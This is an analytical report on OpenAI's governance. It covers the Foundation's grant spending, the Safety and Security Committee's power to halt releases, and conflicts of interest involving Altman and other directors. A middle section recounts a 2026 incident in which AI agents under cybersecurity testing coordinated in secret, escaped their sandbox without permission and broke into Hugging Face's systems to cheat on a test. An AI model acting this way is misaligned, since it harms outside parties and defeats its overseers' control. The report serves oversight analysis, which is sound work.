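The 2025 figure is unfairly low because the Foundation held its new shares for only the last two months of the year. Even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to make its required payout. The 2026 plan is a better test, at about an eighth of what the payout rule would require.

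Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity is as important as where the money goes. He is right, and a charity that controls an AI company could do more good or harm through the company than through its grants, but that is not a reason to make fewer grants.

### Whose interests the grants serve

Not For Private Gain criticises the Foundation for taking nearly five months after the restructuring to make its first full-time hires. It calls the pace surprising because Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. If he is even roughly right, money spent preparing for it now is worth far more than money spent in ten years. Five months is not very long to set up a grant-making organisation from almost nothing, but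 OpenAI had been planning the restructuring for most of a year.

A more serious worry is that the Foundation may pay for things OpenAI Group would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with company money. Whenever the Foundation pays a bill that OpenAI Group would have paid, the company keeps that money, and about three-quarters of the benefit goes to other shareholders.

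The sums could be much larger if OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake goes ahead. OpenAI has not explained whose shares it would hand over. If the company issued new shares, it would dilute every shareholder equally, and the Foundation's 26% holding would fall to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its holding would fall to 21% and the other investors would lose nothing.

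Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spends. The community grants give her view only limited support. In October 2026 the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 organisations, which may use any AI product or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). It had earlier given $450,000 to PICO California, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that has campaigned for stricter oversight of the restructuring. PICO's director said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those the law sets for all charities, and that the group would stay in the coalition.

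Research on AI safety is harder to keep separate from the company's interests. The Foundation plans to pay for independent testing of AI models, but the testers would depend on a funder whose wealth depends on OpenAI. In late 2025, OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI's harms, which some critics called "grantwashing". The Foundation could reduce this problem by giving a large sum to a separate body and letting it choose the testers.

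### Selling the shares or holding them

The main defence of slow spending is that most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares that have no public market yet, and a large seller might have to accept a lower price. OpenAI also argues that as the company succeeds, the stake will be worth more and fund more philanthropy.

Keeping its shares has worked well for the Foundation so far. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December 2026, a share the Foundation kept in October 2025 would be worth roughly twice what it was then, even after allowing for the new shares sold in March. A charity that sold early to meet a 5% target would have given up a lot of money that it could have used for later grants.

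The difficulty of selling shares is a weaker excuse. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026 alone, and the Foundation would have needed to sell shares worth about 7% of that to make a 5% payout. OpenAI Group may have preferred to receive all the investors' money, but the charity's interests are separate from the company's.

Holding all its assets in OpenAI is also risky for the Foundation. If OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose more than the $1 billion it planned to spend in a year. The charity is responsible for halting unsafe releases, but this exposure gives it a financial reason to avoid delays. Eyes on OpenAI wants it to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another member, points to the nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies in California in the 1990s. Regulators made them preserve their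 charitable assets, which went to new foundations with boards separate from the companies.

OpenAI's defenders can cite the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and uses its stake to fund research and health programmes. Critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. It also receives dividends, so it can give away a lot without selling shares.

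A middle course seems better than either extreme. If the Foundation sold about 3% of its holdings each year, it would raise roughly $5 billion a year at the end-of-2025 valuation, enough to meet the $25 billion commitment in five years. It would keep its power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and most of any future growth.

### The pledge by Anthropic's founders

Anthropic has no charity with a large stake in the company, but its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). They can do so without losing voting control.

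The pledge binds the founders, not the company. Anthropic's other investors may keep everything they earn, and a future chief executive would not have made the pledge. Its size depends on how much of Anthropic the founders own. If they held a tenth between them, the pledge would cover 8% of the company, about a third of the share the OpenAI Foundation received.

The founders' promise is also harder to enforce. The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, and an attorney general can sue if it uses them for private benefit. If a founder gave less than promised, or gave it much later, probably nobody could sue unless the founder had signed an agreement with a particular charity. On the other hand, charities that receive the founders' shares could sell them and spend the money as they saw fit, without sharing a board with Anthropic. Their independence would depend on whether the founders give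 to existing charities or set up their own.

Many AI safety organisations are waiting for this kind of money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the next wave of funding depended on two stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's listing in November gave its founders' shares a public price, although insiders usually must wait some months to sell. If the founders' donations end up paying for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies, Anthropic's critics could face the same problem as testers funded by the OpenAI Foundation.

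## Board safety committees and the power to stop a release

Besides appointing directors and giving away money, the OpenAI Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. But the company's most serious known safety failure, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, happened during internal tests and came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the committee had no release to stop.

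### Committees, staff groups and advisory councils

A board safety committee consists of directors the full board has asked to oversee safety. Its members share the board's legal authority and fiduciary duties, and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. A management safety group consists of employees, who usually know the models much better than any director but report to the chief executive. An outside advisory council consists of experts who do not work for the company and can only give advice.

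OpenAI has had all three. It announced its outside council, the Frontier Risk Council, in December 2025. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg Government item, described the council as a group of experienced cyber defenders who would work closely with the company's own teams.

| | Members | Who can remove them | Power | Example at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Directors, usually part-time | The board | Can give management orders | Safety and Security Committee |
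| Management safety group | Employees | The chief executive | Recommends | Safety Advisory Group |
| Outside advisory council | Outside experts | The company | Advises | Frontier Risk Council |

A body's name alone does not show whether it can stop a release or only give advice. A company could appoint its best-known critics to an advisory council and still release whatever it liked.

### How a company can bypass a review

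Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India before the Deployment Safety Board, its joint body with OpenAI, had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, said at the Musk trial that she did not consider this model especially dangerous but wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents" for more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

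Campbell was right to care about the precedent. Microsoft already had the model, and the Deployment Safety Board had no practical means of keeping Microsoft from using it, so the board's power depended on others asking for its approval first. According to Helen Toner, GPT-4 Turbo later went unreviewed after Altman told OpenAI's directors that it didn't need a review.

The SSC could face both problems. It can halt only the releases it hears about, and when OpenAI strengthened the committee in 2024, it promised briefings on the safety tests for "major" releases. Someone has to decide which releases are major. In April 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The committee may still have been briefed on GPT-4.1, but the example shows how much can depend on a label the company applies to its own product.

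### How the SSC gained its powers

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the same month it disbanded its team for controlling AI smarter than people. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Altman, some other directors and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

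The committee was a weak check on Altman. He was responsible for releases as chief executive, helped review them as a committee member, and could vote on the committee's recommendations as a director. The five employees on the committee all worked for him, and by April 2025 only two of them were still in the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and then recommended its own reform. In September 2024, Peters reported for The Verge, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Zico Kolter became chair, joined by Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman was no longer a member, and a spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete why.

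The restructuring agreements of October 2025 kept the SSC inside the nonprofit and gave it a contractual right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The agreements also let it require safeguards, up to and including halting a release. Stokel-Walker notes that it can do so even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The committee's powers also became harder to remove. In 2024 the board that had given the SSC its authority could have revoked it at the next meeting. If the Foundation abolished the committee now, it would break an agreement with California's attorney general, who could sue.

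The agreements did less to separate the committee's members from the company. Only the chair has to stay off OpenAI Group's board, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all sit on it. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody has left since 2024, it now has five members, three of whom owe duties to both the company and the nonprofit. They must consider only the mission when doing committee work, but they also attend the company board meetings where directors discuss revenue.

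### A release decision, step by step

The procedure for releasing a model comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A decision goes through four steps:

1. **Testing.** Staff measure what the model can do in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat.
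2. **Recommendation.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI employees, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It then advises the company's leaders.
3. **Decision.** The chief executive, or someone chosen to decide in his place, accepts or rejects the advice.
4. **Oversight.** The SSC reviews the decision. Since October 2025 it has had a clear right to require more safeguards or halt the release.

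If a new model reached the High threshold for cyberattacks and the Safety Advisory Group wanted to delay its release by a month to improve protection against misuse, Altman could reject that advice. Only the SSC or the full board could then impose the delay.

The SSC's right to halt a model that meets the thresholds matters most when the advisers and Altman agree that the model is ready but the SSC does not. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, and they cover only three kinds of danger. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves could pass every test in the framework, although OpenAI has other policies for such harm.

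Accounts differ on who makes the final decision to release a model at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker writes that the chief executive or a delegate ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the final say to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Both accounts can be true if Altman decides to release a model and the SSC can still block it.

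It is less clear what happens when the committee does nothing. If a release needs the SSC's approval, the committee can delay it by taking longer to ask questions. If the SSC can only halt a release, the model goes out unless the members agree to stop it in time. The restructuring agreements refer to both kinds of power. Neither the contract that would answer this nor the board resolution setting out the committee's authority is public. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to release the resolution.

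The framework doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI last updated it six months before the restructuring. Under its appendix on decision-making, the SSC can review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The restructuring agreements later gave the SSC itself the power to halt a release, which the framework does not reflect. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

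On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with Critical capability for cyberattacks, a case its procedure had not fully provided for. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had paused part of Astra's training and testing in August and announced a list of new protections, and it released the model in early September. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these protections instead of applying a standard written in advance.

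Astra's release is probably the most important decision to come before the SSC so far. The committee could have halted it and evidently did not. Outsiders can't tell whether the members insisted on changes first, approved the company's plan as it stood, or raised no objection.

### The two formal delays

Kolter told the jury in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the SSC had also ended up delaying models many other times because it asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. Nobody had pushed back when the SSC used its authority, he said.

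Kolter's testimony is much better evidence than a press release because he was under oath and described the committee using its power, while OpenAI's announcements had only described the power. Not For Private Gain, which rarely gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, rated the company "compliant" with the commitment on halting releases because of this testimony.

Still, Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. In the published extracts, he did not name the two models or give the reasons for the delays or their length, which leaves outsiders little basis for judging how strict the committee is. A formal request could mean a two-day delay to finish paperwork or a three-month delay to rebuild a safeguard. A request made before October 2025 would not have tested the powers in the restructuring agreements, because the SSC's authority then rested only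 on a decision of OpenAI's board.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays they did not much mind. The best test would be a case in which waiting was expensive and managers wanted to go ahead. OpenAI could publish the number and length of delays, with a general reason for each, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

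The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. Managers who know that Kolter will ask for certain data have a reason to collect it before they set a launch date. But the SSC has to know what to ask, and it depends on the company for most of that knowledge.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

Events in summer 2026 tested how well information about danger moves through OpenAI. The company was testing AI agents for hacking skills and had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents began working together, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the test. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal response comes from the company's own accounts, mainly *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day.

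| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to one of the hacking tests. They saw that agents were leaving messages for one another, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, took it offline and opened a security incident. |
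| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By the next day agents were back on the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not detect it. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. It then connected its own agents with the attack and told Hugging Face. |
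| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests. Staff saw important signs on three occasions before the attack but did not connect them. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen messages in May, and the 27 June responders had found the board.

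OpenAI accepts much of the blame. It acknowledges that it was slow to pass on and act on early warnings, and that some should have led to an earlier response. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later found that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

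Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. After OpenAI published its technical report, Not For Private Gain still could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The SSC probably did not have the full story, since even OpenAI's incident leaders did not. Someone may have told the members about the 5 July security incident without mentioning the messages.

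The first public sign of the committee's involvement came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The company also said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls and their effects. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September.

### Whether the SSC could have stopped the tests

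The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype for internal use only. The decisions that mattered were whether to stop a test on 27 June and whether to restart testing on 7 July. Neither involved a release, so a committee that blocked every OpenAI launch that year would not have prevented the attack.

The SSC's authority extends beyond stopping releases. Under the restructuring agreements, it oversees safety and security practices in both the development and release of models, and its approval right covers the company's "actions relating to safety and security". Read naturally, that includes a decision to run a dangerous test with the usual protections switched off. The Preparedness Framework also applies to some internal uses of models. For example, a model with High capability for cyberattacks needs safeguards against acting on its own aims before OpenAI uses it widely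 inside the company.

Decisions about testing are hard to bring to the committee at all. A launch has a date, a publicity plan and a list of people who must agree, but tests run all the time, and an engineer or on-call responder may decide within minutes whether to continue one. Directors who meet every few weeks can't make those decisions.

A committee can decide in advance what staff must report to it. Suppose the SSC had required staff to report every case in which a model got out of its test environment. Someone should then have told it in late May, or at the latest by 5 July, two days before testing resumed. Kolter could have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and whether the monitoring software was running. Either question might have led OpenAI to connect the May sighting with the July crash. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell lacked this kind of rule when a court allowed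 its shareholders to sue its directors.

OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. In its public summary, the company promises clearer instructions on when to pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These rules would probably have done more to prevent the attack than any vote by directors. The SSC may contribute most by checking that people follow them, for instance by watching an unannounced drill. The summary does not include a rule on when staff must inform the committee.

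The company also slowed its research. It paused one kind of training for its newest models, moved staff to safety and security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives OpenAI credit for this slowdown, though the rest of the article raises concerns. The slowdown is good evidence that the company can stop when it has to, but not evidence about the SSC, whose members may have demanded the pause or may only have heard about it.

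The same uncertainty affects other decisions that involve safety but not a release. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon and whether it had any say in the choices that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

### Part-time directors and the people they rely on

Not For Private Gain argues that the SSC lacks the capacity for its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 the Foundation had no known staff to help them oversee the company. If five directors each gave the committee two days a month, they would contribute a total of 120 working days a year, or about half of one full-time job. Lopatto and Field reported from Kolter's testimony that OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety.

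The SSC can call for those 200 people's test results instead of repeating the tests, which goes some way to answering the criticism. But they report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, and what they know may not reach it. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", and a visiting director would struggle to find out too.

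OpenAI Group must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, which could include staff for the committee. But employees on loan would still have careers at OpenAI to think about, so the committee would do better to hire a few experts of its own at the company's expense. They would need access to test records and internal incident reports, not just managers' presentations to the board. The agreement on resources is not public, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose how much money, how many people and what access to its technology the committee receives.

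Outside organisations helped with the Hugging Face investigation. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour and published their own report. Together they provided far more expertise than five directors could themselves, though only after the attack. OpenAI can cite this as an example of the SSC drawing on outside help, but OpenAI's accounts describe these firms as working with the company, not for the committee.

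The SSC's members were also the wrong people to oversee part of that investigation, because a thorough inquiry should examine whether the committee had set up adequate reporting before the attack. The published reports cover security, the agents' behaviour and the staff's response. An outside lawyer or engineer reporting to the Foundation's full board could still investigate what the committee knew, though most of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

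Christiano's appointment adds expertise to the SSC. The attack came from agents trying to succeed on a test in ways nobody had intended, and he has studied a similar problem for most of his career. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he stresses that these are subjective guesses. He thinks developers should slow down where necessary. A director with those views is likely to ask harder questions than one who considers the danger remote. Christiano wrote that the other members were taking the issues seriously.

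*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, says the appointment looked more like a public relations move than proactive governance because it came during an uproar over safety. The motive matters less than what he can do on the committee. He has one vote, and he depends on the company for information as much as his colleagues do. He could help most by using his knowledge of the field to identify which records the committee should see, and by pressing the Foundation's board to hire people to read them.

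Employees can also bring problems to the committee directly, if they feel safe doing so. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, for reasons they dispute, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, so the SSC could no longer count on hearing from one of the employees who knew most about what the outside investigators had seen.

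## Conflict-of-interest policies

A conflict-of-interest policy sets out what directors and managers should do when a decision they make for an organisation could also benefit them personally. OpenAI promised a stronger one in March 2024 but has not published it. Two years later, the Musk trial revealed that Sam Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI. He testified that he had recused himself from the key decisions, but by his own account he had proposed one of the deals and helped to negotiate another.

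### How such a policy works

Most policies first require directors and senior managers to disclose their investments, outside jobs and close family ties, usually once a year, and to report anything new as it comes up. If a deal involves one of these interests, the person who disclosed it takes no part in the decision. Directors with no interest in the deal then decide whether to approve it, ideally after comparing it with what other suppliers offer. The minutes record what those directors knew, who left the room and why the others approved the deal. Someone who hides an interest may have to hand back the profit, or may lose their job.

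Conflict-of-interest policies differ most in what recusal requires. A narrow rule only bars a person with a conflict from voting on a deal. A broad rule also bars them from suggesting the supplier, negotiating the price, or supervising the staff who compare the bids.

A person has a financial conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose money from a decision. There can also be a conflict of duties, where someone owes loyalty to two organisations whose interests may differ, as OpenAI's dual-board directors do. Altman had both kinds of conflict with Helion Energy, which is developing nuclear fusion power. He chaired its board until March 2026 and owned about a third of the company. Leaving the board ended his conflict of duties, but he kept his shares, so the financial conflict remained.

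Recusal works best for a financial conflict over a single deal, because a director can miss one vote without much harm. It helps little when the conflict affects most of a person's work.

### What Delaware law asks of a conflicted deal

Delaware lets a company do business with its own directors, but the deal's legal protection can depend on who approved it and what they knew. In March 2025, the state rewrote section 144 of its corporation statute, which covers these deals. Now a court cannot block a deal or award damages because a director or officer had an interest in it, as long as most of the directors without an interest approved it in good faith, without gross negligence, and knowing the important facts. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. A company that skipped these steps can still defend the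 deal by showing that it was fair, or that shareholders without an interest approved it after full disclosure.

The old text provided only that a director's interest did not by itself make a deal void, and judges decided how closely to examine the deal. The new text gives companies more certainty and shareholders less room to dispute the price once disinterested directors have agreed to it.

A director with close family, financial or professional ties to someone who gains from a deal may not count as disinterested, even if the director has no stake in the other company.

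The 2025 law also narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before they sue. They can usually get minutes, board papers and directors' independence questionnaires, but not emails and chat messages. Minutes may show that a chief executive left the room for the vote on a supplier, but they are much less likely to show who first suggested that supplier.

### What is known of OpenAI's policy

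Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. OpenAI Group's board must also have three committees made up entirely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for compensation, and one for nominating and governance.

The memorandum does not define "robust", so a court would struggle to decide whether a policy fell short. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to amend its governance guidelines, but the memorandum does not mention approval for changes to the conflict policy. Unless the policy is part of the guidelines, the company can probably weaken it without anyone else's approval.

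As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the three committees existed, or of who sat on them. An audit committee of some kind probably exists. A letter to Altman from the US House Oversight Committee (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the board created one after his return to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. According to the same report, the directors who dismissed him in 2023 knew so little about his investments that they could not tell how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Better disclosure to the board would fix that problem even if his investments were never made public.

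### Who decides whether a director is independent

The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgement. The company's nine directors therefore judge one another's independence, without needing approval from anyone outside the board.

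Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom sit on the company's board:

- Altman invests in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- David Vélez runs Nubank, a customer.
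- Robin Vince runs BNY, also a customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

That leaves Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Three is not a majority of nine, so the board has to count at least two of the others as independent to keep its promise to California. Obsolete reported at the time of the restructuring that OpenAI had listed Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" on this point and has asked it which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

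Boards of listed companies also judge their own members' independence, but stock exchanges set some limits they cannot waive. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director who works for a customer or supplier is not independent if, in any of the past three years, that firm's payments to or from the listed company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater. Under this rule, a bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year without disqualifying its chief executive. A start-up with $150 million in revenue would have a limit of $3 million, which it might well exceed if its main product ran on OpenAI's models. Vince would probably pass this test much more easily than Taylor.

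If OpenAI lists its shares, it might not have to meet all of the exchange's rules. The exchanges don't require a company to have a majority-independent board if one holder has more than half the votes for electing directors, and the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's whole board. The promise to California would still apply, and the board would set the standard.

Listing would also give the board's judgement more weight in court. Under the 2025 Delaware law, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, judges must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which the director is not a party. To rebut that presumption, a shareholder needs substantial and specific facts about the director's interest or relationships, and may have only the minutes and questionnaires as sources.

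### Altman's outside investments

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, and what those holdings were worth at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reports that the largest were Helion ($1.7 billion), the payments company Stripe ($633 million) and Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs ($258 million). Those three holdings total almost $2.6 billion.

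Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, so he does not profit directly when its value rises, but this also makes his outside stakes harder to manage. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, the Foundation would bear about $26 million of the loss through its shares. Altman's share of Helion's gain would be about $33 million, with no offsetting loss on OpenAI shares. A founder who owned a large part of both companies would bear part of OpenAI's loss.

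The table sets out the main cases, including directors' ties to customers and a fund that Altman once owned.

| Deal or tie | Who had the interest | Who approved it | Recusal | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion: agreements on future energy, 2024 and March 2026 | Altman, with about a third of Helion | Not known | Altman says he recused himself from the 2024 deal at both companies | OpenAI has bought no power so far; the 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity |
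| Reddit: $200 million data deal, May 2024 | Altman, with shares worth over $600 million when Reddit listed that March | OpenAI's board, for the final terms | Altman took part in the talks but left approval to the board | The board wanted him involved because he had the most context |
| Cerebras: computing contract worth over $20 billion | Altman ($3.2 million); Brockman and D'Angelo (amounts not known) | Not known | Not known | Not known |
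| Sierra: customer and "Frontier Partner" | Taylor, its chief executive | Not known | Not known | OpenAI lists Taylor as independent |
| Quora, Nubank and BNY: customers | D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince, their chief executives | Not known | Not known | OpenAI lists D'Angelo as independent |
| OpenAI Startup Fund, 2021 to 2024 | Altman, its legal owner | Not known | Not known | A temporary arrangement that brought him no financial gain |

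### Helion and the limits of recusal

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and put in another $375 million in 2021. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. Helion signed its first agreement with OpenAI in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

Molo asked Altman what recusal had meant in practice. According to GeekWire, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This narrow recusal left him free to suggest Helion in the first place, which may have mattered more than his vote. He also said securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI. Every decision to buy power from another source affects how much OpenAI might later want from Helion, so he could not have avoided the conflict by leaving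 the room for one agenda item.

The House committee's letter, also citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a bigger proposal. Altman reportedly suggested that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. His $1.65 billion stake would then have been worth over $10 billion on paper, a gain of about $9 billion, though he could not easily have sold the shares at that price. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an online channel for discussing the investment because they feared that their comments might end up in court. Even if a chief executive doesn't vote on a deal like this, the staff who assess it know what he owns.

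OpenAI could reasonably choose Helion as a supplier. It needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft has already agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant from 2028. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, but it has its own engineers and had no obvious reason to enrich Altman. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and had left Helion's board so that the two companies could explore partnerships. But Helion has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power. Any valuation of Helion therefore depends heavily on judgement, so disinterested directors need an outside valuation and advice from people who do not report to Altman.

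Stoke Space may be a similar case to Helion. GeekWire cites a Wall Street Journal report that in summer 2025 Altman approached the rocket company, in which he has invested, about working with OpenAI on data centres in space.

Someone also has to take over when the chief executive steps aside. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the obvious candidate, but the House letter notes that he holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. His stake in OpenAI, however, is worth nearly $30 billion, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI president discloses his $30b stake in the company* (2026). That gives him a strong reason to get OpenAI a good price, which probably outweighs his interest in pleasing Altman.

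### Reddit, Cerebras and the Startup Fund

Altman took part in negotiating the Reddit deal while he held a large stake in Reddit. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms, an arrangement he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He said the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action.

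The board may have had good reasons to want him there, and its approval was a real safeguard. But most of a deal's terms are settled before it reaches the board, and directors can usually only accept the result or send it back. Most people would not say that someone who helped negotiate those terms had recused himself.

Cerebras, which makes AI chips, looks like a much less serious conflict for Altman, although the contract is far larger. His $3.2 million stake is less than a thousandth of his net worth, which Forbes puts at $4 billion. Molo described the contract as worth $10 billion, while Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* cites a figure of over $20 billion from the chipmaker's listing documents. OpenAI committed to buying 750 megawatts of computing capacity, with an option to expand to 2 gigawatts by 2030, and lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest. In return, OpenAI received warrants,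 which give it the right to acquire up to 33.4 million shares.

Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that Cerebras's stock-market listing could eventually bring OpenAI more than $5 billion. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason for the deal, apart from anyone's personal investments. *OpenAI Report Card* says that two other insiders, Brockman and D'Angelo, also held equity in Cerebras, but doesn't give amounts. If D'Angelo's stake was material, the board should not have counted him as a disinterested director.

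The conflict-of-interest concern about the OpenAI Startup Fund was over Altman's control of it more than profit. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned it. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. In May 2024, Helen Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned it.

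Control of the fund passed from Altman to Ian Hathaway, one of its partners, at the end of March 2024, three weeks after the board announced its stronger conflict policy. The timing suggests that the new policy or the press coverage had some effect, though OpenAI did not attribute the change to either. Even if Altman made no money from the fund, as its owner he could influence which start-ups got OpenAI's backing, so the directors should have known that he owned it.

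### Directors who run OpenAI's customers

Sierra and Quora already used OpenAI's technology when the board announced its stronger conflict-of-interest policy, as O'Brien and Hadero noted that day. The board has since added the chief executives of two more customers.

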